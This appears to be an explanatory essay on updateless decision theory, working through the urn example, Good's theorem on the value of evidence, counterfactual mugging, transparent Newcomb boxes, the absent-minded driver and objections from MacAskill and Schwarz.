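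The same participant pointed out that a UDT agent might act on a function that had nothing to do with rights, virtues or moral laws. They suggested saying that all deontologists are UDT agents, rather than that UDT agents are deontologists. The juror is a counterexample to the claim that all deontologists are UDT agents. McAllister resisted the suggestion for a different reason. He was reasonably comfortable with human deontologists and was using them to understand UDT, so explaining them through UDT would only have made them harder to understand.

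Another forum post compared Kant with UDT on different grounds. Kant asks you to choose as if you were choosing for all rational agents, and a UDT agent chooses for every agent that runs the same algorithm. The post's author concluded that the similarity was superficial, since Kant wasn't a consequentialist. The similarity concerns how many agents a decision covers, so it doesn't support the claim about data. An agent could choose for all its copies and still update on what it sees.

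McAllister's agent is also an unusual deontologist, because it is entirely satisfied with having done the right thing and doesn't mind what happens next. Critics often accuse duty-based ethics of excessive concern with one's own moral purity. In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, Schuessler (2020) argues that deontologists need not have this concern, because they differ from consequentialists mainly in their assumptions about moral accountability. If he is right, people who follow duties may have less in common with McAllister's agent than its name suggests.

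### What the agent needs its data for

A later forum comment better explains the difference between updateful and updateless agents. To act, a UDT agent needs as much knowledge of the world as any other agent, but it differs in "when (or what for)" it needs that knowledge. An updateful agent uses its knowledge early, to decide what would be best. An updateless agent is easier to picture as first choosing a strategy for all situations, then using its knowledge to carry out the part that fits the present one.

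What an algorithm uses evidence for distinguishes updateless from updateful algorithms more reliably than when it uses it. The timing can vary, since an updateless program may receive its data before it works out its policy, and someone can write an updateful agent's list of decisions before any data arrives. The comment allows for this. It adds that in practice an agent would need knowledge from the start to decide efficiently, and that updatelessness is a principle for designing algorithms, not for running them. A program that learned the coin had landed tails and used that fact to reduce its computation would still be updateless, as long as it still gave heads a weight of one half in the calculation.

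This suggests a test that doesn't involve lists at all. Give an algorithm different pieces of news and see whether its scores for whole policies change. In counterfactual mugging, the scores for the policy of paying when asked would be:

| News received | Updateless score | Updateful score |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| The coin landed heads | +$4,950 | +$10,000 |
| The coin landed tails | +$4,950 | −$100 |

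The test also works when the two agents behave the same way. In the bag of coins bet, the policy of always betting has an updateless score of $2.50 whatever the result of the first toss, while its updateful score is $5 after heads and −$5 after tails.

One reader of McAllister's post asked why an agent would spend computing time finding out which world is actual if it cares about all of them equally. Strictly speaking, the agent needs to know only what input it has received, not which world is actual, because the input determines which entry applies. In the problem of the two copies, for example, copy 1 needs to know its number but doesn't need to conclude anything else about the world.

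### Whether "right" explains anything

The data-source argument fails, so Nesov's original complaint is still unanswered. He thought McAllister had put the whole agent in an opaque box and labelled it an officially approved way to compute. Dai similarly asked how interpreting an agent as caring only about whether its act is right helped anyone understand UDT in particular, since you could interpret any possible agent that way.

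McAllister replied that he was offering a "stance", a term he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and wasn't giving guidelines for designing an algorithm or suggesting any change to UDT. When you take Dennett's intentional stance, you describe something in terms of beliefs and desires because this helps you organise what you know about its behaviour, and you don't have to claim that the description is literally true. McAllister had changed the title of his post from "UDT agents are deontologists" to "UDT agents as deontologists" to make this clear. He said that readers who only wanted to build an agent and collect the utility would find nothing in it for them.

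This answers the complaint about design well, but it is a weaker answer to Dai, who was asking what the stance adds. Part of McAllister's response was to distinguish the builder's goals from what the agent regards as its own goals, and that distinction has some merit. An ordinary agent chooses using the probabilities it believes, so you can explain its choices by saying that it wants good results and has certain beliefs about how to get them. That explanation fails for a UDT agent facing Omega, because the agent is certain of tails but chooses as if heads were still an even chance. You also need to explain why it keeps using a weight it no longer believes, and one possible explanation is that it counts doing so as right.

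*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, another post meant to change the framing but not the advice, suggests thinking of these decisions as something like cooperating with your past self. Its author hopes this will make the advice easier to accept for people who find it absurd. On that account, you pay Omega because you would have wanted the bargain before the toss, when you actually thought heads and tails were equally likely. McAllister's deontologist has no such reason for using one half. It uses that number because the builder put it there, and it would use nine tenths if the builder had put that there instead.

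## How can an algorithm that never updates still learn from what it sees?

Dai's updateless procedure can reproduce the effect of updating when a problem calls for it, even though an agent using it still gives heads a weight of one half after seeing tails. Without this ability, the agent would predict the tenth ball from an urn as though it had never seen the other nine. *Towards a New Decision Theory* demonstrates the ability with an urn example titled "Return of Bayes", which comes straight after counterfactual mugging.

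### Ten balls from an urn

The urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability, p, that the next ball will be red. It scores log p if the ball is red and log(1 − p) if it is white, with logarithms to base 2. A prediction that is certain and right scores zero, the maximum, a prediction of 1/2 scores −1 whichever ball is drawn, and a prediction that is certain and wrong scores minus infinity. The agent wants the highest average total over the ten draws.

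This scoring rule gives the agent no reason to misstate its probabilities. If red has probability q, a prediction of p scores q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p equals q.

The agent's observation is the history, meaning the colours drawn so far, and a policy assigns a prediction to every history. The prior treats all the orders in which the balls could come out as equally likely. Take the entry for the history "red", where one ball has come out and it was red. The first two balls are both red with probability 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and they are red then white with probability 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. So a prediction of p after "red" adds this much to the policy's expected total:

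(2/9) log p + (5/18) log(1 − p)

Raising p increases the first term and lowers the second. The gain and the loss balance when (2/9)/p = (5/18)/(1 − p), which gives p = 4/9. Four of the nine balls left are red, so an agent that updated would also predict 4/9. But the weights 2/9 and 5/18 add up to only 1/2, because the other half of the prior is still on the worlds where the first ball is white. Those worlds don't affect this entry because the agent never uses it there. Updating would double both weights so that they add up to one, which would double the value of every possible prediction and leave 4/9 as the best.

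The same calculation works for every history, and the best prediction is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Dai expected the agent to reach this rule by deduction. He printed a sample run:

| Draw | Red balls left | Balls left | Predicted probability of red | Ball drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.500 | Red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.444 | Red | −1.17 |
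| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.375 | White | −0.68 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.429 | White | −0.81 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 0.500 | Red | −1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.400 | Red | −1.32 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.250 | Red | −2.00 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0 | White | 0 |

The total is −7.98, and it would be the same for any other order. The ten colours can come out in 252 orders, the policy effectively gives each order a probability of 1/252, and the logarithm of 1/252 is −7.98. An agent whose predictions couldn't depend on the history would do best to say 1/2 every time, for a total of −10. Seeing the balls therefore raises the total by about two points for an agent that never updates.

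The agent is learning in the ordinary sense, since its predictions change with what it sees, but everything it has learned is in the history. Without the history, it would go back to predicting 1/2, because nothing else in it has changed. An updateful agent could discard the history and keep its revised probabilities.

What the agent learns also depends on how its prior connects one draw to the next. If someone put each ball back before drawing again, the same calculation would correctly give 1/2 after every history. An agent whose prior wrongly treated the draws as independent would also predict 1/2 when the balls aren't put back, and updating wouldn't help it.

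### When planning and updating agree

The urn is an instance of a general result with a short proof. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let o(w) be the observation the agent makes in that world. The expected utility of a policy f is the sum, over all worlds, of P(w) times the payoff of f in w.

Now suppose that the payoff in each world depends only on the world and on the action taken after the observation made there. Write it as u(a, w), where a is that action. You can then group the worlds by what the agent observes in them:

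EU(f) = Σₒ [ Σ P(w) × u(f(o), w) ]

The outer sum runs over observations, and the sum in brackets runs over the worlds where the agent observes o. Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, f(o). Changing f(o) doesn't affect any other bracket, so you can find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation separately.

An updateful agent that has observed o gives the remaining worlds the probabilities P(w)/P(o), where P(o) is the prior probability of observing o. It chooses the action a with the highest value of:

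Σ [P(w) / P(o)] × u(a, w)

This is the bracket for o divided by P(o). Since P(o) is positive and the same for every action, dividing by it doesn't change which action scores highest. The two agents therefore choose the same action, unless several are tied for best, in which case they may choose differently but neither does worse. If an observation has a prior probability of zero, its bracket is zero whatever the entry, and updating on it would mean dividing by zero, so the result doesn't cover such cases.

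The proof relies on there being no cross-branch dependence. If two policies assign the same action to the observation made in a world, the payoff in that world must be the same under both, however much they differ elsewhere. Yudkowsky's entry on updateless theories uses this condition to define the problems that are fair to an updateful agent, which are those where its payoff depends only on its behaviour given the inputs it actually received. For an updateless agent, the fair problems also include those where the payoff depends on its behaviour given any input. Counterfactual mugging is one of these, since the payoff after heads depends on the action the policy assigns to tails.

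The proof also makes three less obvious assumptions. First, the policy doesn't affect what the agent observes. Second, the value of a policy is a weighted sum over worlds. This excludes some agents that Dai allowed for, who care about one world differently depending on what happens in another. Third, both agents expect the same payoff from the same action in the same world. In Newcomb's problem, two people who disagree about whether taking only the closed box would get them the million may choose differently even if neither updates.

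In the urn problem, the agent acts ten times in each world. The scores add up, so the expected total still splits into one sum for each history. An investor whose second decision depends on how much money the first one left can't fill in the entries as independently. But she can work backwards, settling the last decision first and then the one before it. Updating as she goes leads to the same plan, as long as nothing depends on what she would have done on another branch.

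### Two correct probabilities

The arguments for why updateful agents should use evidence began with a puzzle about why anyone should. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires you to take all your available evidence into account when you calculate a probability. Many who shared Carnap's approach held that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. In 1957, A. J. Ayer pointed out that this view makes the principle hard to defend. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts his example of someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and everything else the bettor knows. If probability is a logical relation, both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why the second was a better guide to betting.

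The logician Janina Hosiasson had raised the same puzzle in 1931 with a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, since 12 of the 52 cards in a pack are court cards. Then you notice a mark on the back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. The 3/13 is still correct relative to what you knew before, but you would rather base your bet on 1/5.

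The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1967, in a note of three pages. He proved that an agent who updates, and who can make an observation for free before choosing, never has a lower expected utility than if it had chosen straight away. The bet on the coin from the bag shows how the proof goes. This table splits the value of betting, under the prior, according to how the first toss lands:

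| | First toss heads | First toss tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +$3.75 | −$1.25 | +$2.50 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Better of the two | $3.75 | $0 | $3.75 |

If you can't see the first toss, you have to pick a whole row, and the better row is worth $2.50. If you can see it, you pick the better cell in each column, which gets you $3.75. Choosing column by column can never be worse than sticking to one row, because you could always choose the same row in every column. Good's inequality is the general form of this, with g(k, j) as the entry for result k and act j:

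Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result, because then the observation couldn't improve your choice. Otherwise, looking first is strictly better.

After seeing heads, an updateful agent values the bet at $5. To work out in advance what looking is worth, it multiplies that $5 by the 3/4 probability of heads and gets $3.75, the figure in the table. Skyrms sets out this step in full in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent divides by the probability of each result when it updates, then multiplies by the same probability when it averages over results, so the probability cancels. The same cancellation makes the two agents agree in the proof above.

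Good justified gathering new evidence, while Carnap's principle is about using the evidence you already have. Good argued that his justification covers both, because you can think of existing evidence as a record, and consulting a record is itself an observation. Dai's design also treats memory as part of the input.

Good's reply makes the principle depend on the record being easy to consult, and sometimes it isn't. In *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, Suppes (1966) considered estimating the chance that a man named Jones will live at least another fifteen years. If you know Jones personally, you may be unable to list everything you know that bears on the question.

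Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Hosiasson gave a related argument about repeated bets in the paper with the playing card. Good assumed that an observation makes some statement certain, but a glimpse of a ball in poor light might only raise your probability that it is red from 0.5 to 0.8. Graves (1989) extended the theorem to this kind of evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

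### Free information that does harm

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post on the assumptions behind the theorem's proof, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Skyrms had earlier listed several of those assumptions and given examples where they fail.

The case for accepting an observation assumes that looking doesn't change what you are looking at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, but he lights it to check that it's dry, which uses it up. The case also assumes that your future self will update correctly and then choose well. You should turn down an observation if a villain is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you believe the opposite of what you observe. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option, should turn it down too.

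Wheeler answers that in every supposed exception to Good's principle, learning has a hidden drawback. This is plainly right about the match, because testing it used it up. But if the defence is extended to every case, the principle becomes rather less useful, because you can't tell whether it applies until you have looked for everything that might go wrong with having the information.

Using evidence can also harm someone other than the person deciding. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses Good's proof to justify the principle, then considers an apparent conflict with rules against discrimination, which bar decisions based on certain facts about applicants, such as their sex. An employer might gain by using such facts, but Good's theorem concerns only the gain to the person deciding.

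Good also assumed that a choice isn't itself evidence about the state of the world. Evidential decision theory drops this assumption and values an act by how good it would be to learn that you had chosen it. Skyrms used Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem then fails. Suppose the predictor lets an agent look inside the closed box before choosing, and its predictions are just as accurate for those who get this offer. An evidential agent that updates knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because doing so will then get it $1,000 more. But taking both boxes is a sign that the closed box is empty, so the agent refuses to look.

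### The same result for policies

An updateless agent has a simpler argument for wanting to see its data. Among its policies are those that ignore the observation and assign the same action to every entry. These are the only policies open to an agent that can't see anything. Call the set of them C, and call the set of all policies F. Since every member of C is also in F:

max EU(f) over F ≥ max EU(f) over C

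Adding options can't lower the value of the best one, so being able to respond to data never makes an updateless agent worse off by its own standard. In the urn example, it raises the value of the best option from −10 to −7.98.

The argument applies more widely than the proof that planning and updating agree, because it doesn't need the payoffs to split up by observation. It covers the two numbered copies, who need their numbers to be sure of getting paid, and the offer to look in the closed box. "Take only the closed box, whatever you see" is one of the policies in F. If the predictor is as accurate as before, that policy is worth as much as it was without the offer, so the updateless agent has no reason to refuse to look.

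This holds only if nobody reacts to the agent's ability to respond to what it sees. Suppose an insurer bases the price of cover against an illness on the average risk. If customers can take a test first, the insurer may expect those with bad results to buy and those with good results to stay away, so it raises the price for everybody who could have taken the test. A customer who always meant to buy, whatever the result, now pays more. She can still choose to buy regardless of the result, but that choice is worth less than it was when she couldn't be tested. The loss comes from the insurer's response to what she could find out, and an updateful customer would suffer it too.

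### Updating as the best plan for belief

Planning ahead can itself lead an agent to update. An updating rule is a policy for which probabilities to adopt after each observation, so an agent can use its current probabilities to judge which rule is best. In 1976, P. M. Brown answered this question for an agent that will act on whatever beliefs the rule gives it. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) lays out the argument. After each observation, the act that maximises expected utility under the updated probabilities does at least as well, by those probabilities, as the act that any other rule would lead to. Weighting these expected utilities by the prior probability of each observation and adding them up gives each rule's expected utility under the prior. By that measure, no other rule beats updating, and in some decision problems every other rule does worse.

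Brown's agent cares about the results of its acts. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, wanted a justification based on the beliefs themselves, so they gave the agent an epistemic utility function, which scores its probabilities against the actual state of the world. They proved that, under certain conditions, updating is the only rule that maximises the expected score. The main condition, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*, is strong propriety: when expected scores are calculated using any set of probabilities, that set must score higher than every other. The logarithmic score in Dai's urn has this property for a prediction about a single ball, which is why the agent could do no better than honestly report 4/9.

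The proof also assumes that the score in each world depends only on that world and on the beliefs the agent holds in it. This is the condition of no cross-branch dependence again, applied to beliefs instead of actions. If someone paid you after heads for the beliefs you would have held after tails, the proof would fail.

The two kinds of agent are therefore less opposed than they first appear. Greaves and Wallace's agent uses its prior to choose a whole rule, as UDT1.1 does. An updateless agent that wanted only accurate beliefs would state the updated probabilities, so after seeing tails it would say that the coin had certainly landed tails. McAllister's deontologist is coherent for the same reason, since it can give one answer about what is true and use a different number to decide what to do.

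### Keeping to the plan

Economists have derived updating differently, from a requirement they call dynamic consistency. Roughly, if you make the best plan you can for every contingency, you should still be willing to follow it when one of them arises. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that an agent that maximises expected utility can meet this requirement only by updating in the standard way, at least for observations it didn't rule out in advance.

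With the coin from the bag, for example, your best plan before the first toss is to bet only after heads. If you saw heads and then gave a second head a probability of 1/2 instead of 5/6, the bet would seem to be worth −$5, so you would decline it and abandon your plan. For any probability other than 5/6, there are odds at which you would depart from your best plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff compare a plan only with alternatives that give the same results if the observation doesn't occur. Without this restriction, they argue, sensible people would count as inconsistent. If you divide a fixed budget among bets on several horses, you will wish afterwards that you had put it all on the winner, but that doesn't make your plan bad. Their axiom therefore doesn't compare paying Omega with refusing, since the two give different results after heads.

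A more ambitious derivation doesn't assume expected utility. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) started from the axioms that the statistician L. J. Savage had used to derive expected utility. They replaced only the sure-thing principle, under which your preference between two bets shouldn't depend on a payment both would make in the same circumstances. Its replacement was a strong form of dynamic consistency, which preserves the agent's ranking of alternatives as well as its chosen plan. From these axioms they derived that the agent must have ordinary probabilities and revise them by updating.

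Many people's choices don't fit that picture, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. Hanany and Klibanoff use a version of his example with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on black than on red. But if yellow also wins on either bet, most would rather bet on red, because they know that exactly eighty balls are red or yellow.

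One way to model such a person is to give her a set of priors and have her judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. Say she thinks the chance of red is somewhere between 1/4 and 5/12. Before she bets, someone tells her whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she updates every prior in the set:

| | Bet on black | Bet on red | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead, yellow loses | 1/3 | 1/4 | Black |
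| Planning ahead, yellow wins | 7/12 | 2/3 | Red |
| After hearing "not yellow", in either case | 4/9 | 3/7 | Black |

When yellow wins, she plans to bet on red but then bets on black. No predictor is involved, and nothing she does affects any other branch. She departs from her plan because she doesn't value a policy by a weighted sum over worlds, so the equivalence proof doesn't apply to her.

Hanany and Klibanoff restore her consistency by having her update only some of her priors. If yellow would have won, she keeps the priors that make red at least as likely as black, and bets on red as planned. If yellow would have lost, she keeps those that make black at least as likely, and bets on black. They need a weaker form of dynamic consistency than Epstein and Le Breton's, because they prove that no rule of their kind could preserve her full ranking. An updateless agent with the same set of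 priors would get the same result without a rule for revising them. It would choose its policy using the whole set and then follow it.

The drawback is that she draws different conclusions from the same announcement, depending on what yellow would have paid. This violates a principle that economists call consequentialism, which has little to do with the moral theory of the same name. As Galanis defines it, your preferences after an observation shouldn't depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that didn't happen. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates can satisfy both this principle and dynamic consistency. An agent that pays Omega violates the principle, because its decision depends on a prize it can no longer win.

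## When does refusing to update change the decision, and is the change rational?

Updating and planning ahead lead to the same decision as long as the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does after the observation it makes there. Counterfactual mugging breaks that condition. Let x be 1 if your policy's entry for being asked after tails is "pay", and 0 if it is "refuse". Your expected gain under the prior is then:

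EU = 1/2 × $10,000x − 1/2 × $100x

The first term comes from the heads world and the second from the tails world, and x appears in both. Because of this cross-branch dependence, you can't find the best entry for tails by looking at the tails world alone. An updateful agent that has seen tails considers only that world. It drops the first term and doubles the second, which leaves −$100x, so it sets x to 0. As with the urn, the doubling doesn't change which choice is best. The two agents disagree because the updateful one drops a term that x affects.

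Cross-branch dependence doesn't always change the decision. If Omega offered only $90 after heads, x would still appear in both terms, but paying would lose $5 on average under the prior, and both agents would refuse.

### Paying not to know

Good's theorem, under which free evidence never lowers an updateful agent's expected utility, doesn't cover cases like this. Suppose Omega explains the game before the toss, unlike in Nesov's version. The agent can decide whether to pay after looking at the coin or while the coin is still covered. It can't commit itself beforehand. Assume also that it expects Omega's prediction to match whatever it decides, so that updating is the only thing at issue.

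If the agent looks first, it will refuse to pay after tails. Omega will predict this and give it nothing after heads, so its expected gain is $0. If the agent decides while the coin is covered, it still gives heads and tails equal weight, so it agrees to pay, and its expected gain is $4,950. Before the toss, it would pay up to $4,950 to avoid learning the result before it chooses. At a price of $4,949, it would end up $5,051 richer after heads and $5,049 poorer after tails, for an average gain of $1.

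An updateless agent wouldn't pay anything to keep the coin covered. It agrees to pay Omega whether or not it has looked, so it expects $4,950 in both cases.

Information can do similar harm in a series of ordinary bets. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

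An updateful agent that follows evidential decision theory always bets on the Red Sox. If it hears that it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. It expects to win once and lose nine times, finishing $7 down. Without the predictions, it would have bet on the Yankees every time and expected to finish $7 up, so it should be willing to pay up to $14 before the series to avoid them.

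An updateless agent avoids the loss because "bet on the Yankees whatever you hear" is the best policy under the prior. But an updating agent that follows causal decision theory also avoids it, because its bet has no effect on who wins. In this example, changing how the agent works out the consequences of its choice can fix the problem. That doesn't help in counterfactual mugging once the agent has seen tails, since causal and evidential agents that update both refuse to pay.

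### Two transparent boxes

They also agree with each other in a version of Newcomb's problem where you can see into both boxes. One box always contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to take just that box on seeing it full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses this problem to illustrate the question of how an agent should use its observations. You might see the second box full or empty, and in each case you can take one box or both, so there are four policies.

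| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Payoff with a perfect predictor | Average payoff if the predictor is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only that box | Take only that box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only that box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take only that box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

An updateful agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because that gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it sees an empty box, it again takes both, because that gets it $1,000 instead of nothing. Each choice looks $1,000 better when the agent makes it, but together they form the policy in the last row. A perfect predictor leaves the second box empty for any agent with that policy, so the agent gets $1,000. No policy in the table pays $1,001,000 with a perfect predictor.

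In counterfactual mugging, the coin determines what you observe regardless of your policy, but in this problem, what your policy has you do if you see a full box helps determine whether you see one. The proof that planning and updating agree assumed that the policy doesn't affect the observations, so it doesn't apply here.

The 99% figures follow from a calculation by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. In their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best results. Their preferred version compares whole policies. When their agent sees the million and imagines taking both boxes, it imagines the function giving a different output, rather than imagining that it leaves with $1,001,000. The predictor would probably have foreseen that output, so in the imagined world the box is probably empty.

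The second policy in the table earns an extra $10 because the predictor sometimes leaves the box empty by mistake. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains, the agent is then free to take the $1,000, because the prediction concerned only what it would do on seeing a full box. With an opaque box, taking only that box is worth $990,000, so being able to see inside is worth $10 to an updateless agent. An updateful evidential agent would earn $990,000 with an opaque box and $11,000 with a transparent one, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside.

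These results depend on the exact wording of the predictor's rule. In Meacham's looser version, the predictor fills the box if it expects you to take one box, without specifying what you would see. If you would take only that box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, either prediction would come true. Meacham assumes that in that case the predictor leaves the box empty, so this policy earns only $1,000. To get the million, you have to be willing to leave the $1,000 behind even when the other box is empty.

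Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes to a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. If your life is worth $1,000,000 to you, the payoffs match those of the boxes. Yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from which part of the story is more vivid, or from the feeling that not paying would betray someone who saved your life. That is an equally good reason to distrust the intuition that you should pay the driver and the intuition that you should take both boxes.

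### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, economists were debating a conflict between planning and acting that involves no predictor. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver going home on a motorway at night. If he takes the first exit, he reaches a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. If he takes the second, he gets home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

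He can make only one observation, that he is at an exit, so his policy has only one entry, which he may have to use twice. Let p be the probability that he continues when he reaches an exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is:

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

His expected payoff is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he couldn't randomise, his best option would be to continue both times and get 1.

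Now suppose that he reaches an exit and thinks again. Under his plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. Over many such drives, three out of every five exits he reached would be first exits, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If he could choose a new p to use from here on, its expected payoff would be:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

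When the driver reaches an exit, his expected payoff is highest if he continues with probability 1/3, so he now wants to abandon his plan. He hasn't learned anything surprising, because he knew when he set off that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that a rational driver's plan could conflict with his later judgement.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver was claiming too much control. At an exit, he decides only whether to leave there. If he reaches another exit, he will make a separate decision, with no memory of this one. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, with a probability of 2/3 of continuing, and compare his two options at this one:

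| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

If he continues from the first exit, he has a 1/3 chance of leaving at the second, which pays 4, and otherwise drives on to the motel, which pays 1. Continuing from the first exit is therefore worth 2 on average. The two options are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

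Their answer shows that a driver who updates can stick to the best plan in this problem, but a bad plan can also pass their test. Suppose the payoffs were 7 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 22 for the motel. The best plan is to continue both times and get 22. But a driver who expects to leave at every exit can be sure he is at the first one. Leaving is worth 7, and continuing would take him to the second exit, where he expects to leave and get 0. So he leaves, as he expected, and gets 7. UDT1 had the same fault when it got $10 instead of $20. A driver who compares whole policies under the prior chooses to continue, without having to work out which exit he has reached.

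### Wishing you were bound

The main argument for updatelessness starts from the fact that an updateful agent would bind itself to pay Omega if it could do so before the toss. It would also want to bind itself to take only the full box if it heard about the transparent boxes before the predictor acted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an action, it is also rational to act as though you had. An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself, which takes foresight and may cost money.

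*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* applies the argument to blackmail. A computer program has become rich by trading shares. A researcher who can read its code and predict what it will do has written a virus that would cost him and the program at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million will stop it, and he will release it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. A program that updates will pay once it finds the virus, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases it. He would not release it if the program's policy were to refuse.

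The program has to bind itself before the prediction. Suppose the researcher copied the program's original code yesterday and makes his prediction from the copy. If the program counts only what its choices can cause, it has no reason to bind itself today, since nothing it does can change yesterday's code. Choosing whole policies doesn't solve this if the program still counts only causal effects. It also has to recognise that the copy runs the same algorithm and will reach the same decision. Updatelessness is therefore only part of what UDT needs to resist blackmail.

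Philosophers were already discussing whether to act as if bound by an earlier plan. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen considered people who know they will later want to abandon their plans. They can predict the change of mind and work around it, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. McClennen defended another response, resolute choice, in which a person adopts the best plan and carries it out without such constraints, even when they would otherwise prefer to do something else.

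Resolute choice means keeping to plans you have actually adopted, so a resolute person would pay Omega if they had planned to before the toss. But in Nesov's problem you hear of the game after the toss, too late to have adopted a plan. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen using its prior, even if it never considered the matter before.

Meacham examines a common defence of the standard theories, which blames their bad results on the agent's inability to bind itself. The defence comes from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who in 2004 described a problem in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. He offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any single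 piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could stop after a hundred pieces and keep almost all of the apple's value.

Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that Eve was rational but unlucky to be in a situation that exploits people who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle and compares it to an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appealing to the option of choosing at random.

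The argument for updatelessness depends on rejecting this principle too. If the principle is correct, an updateful agent does nothing wrong by refusing to pay Omega, and is only unlucky that it had no chance to commit before the toss. Meacham also points out that, without the principle, evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself. Before seeing the transparent boxes, an evidential agent would expect to do better by following a rule of always taking one box. This is awkward for the theory, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do after seeing the million. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* lists Meacham's own proposal among those similar to Dai's.

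### Paying for nothing

The main objection to paying Omega is that once you know the coin landed tails, you lose $100 and get nothing. You may wish you had been able to commit earlier, but that doesn't make paying any better now. Paying also violates a principle that William MacAskill proposed in a 2019 critique of functional decision theory. Under this principle, which he called Guaranteed Payoffs, when you are certain what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most.

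MacAskill's own example has much higher stakes. You must take one of two boxes, and you can see that the left one contains a bomb that will kill you. Taking the right one costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one, and she makes a mistake once in 10^24 cases. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box even if you see a bomb there saves you $100 almost every time and kills you with a probability of 1 in 10^24. Unless your death is as bad for you as losing $10^26, an updateless agent takes the box with the bomb.

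Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but his objection applies to it. He imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

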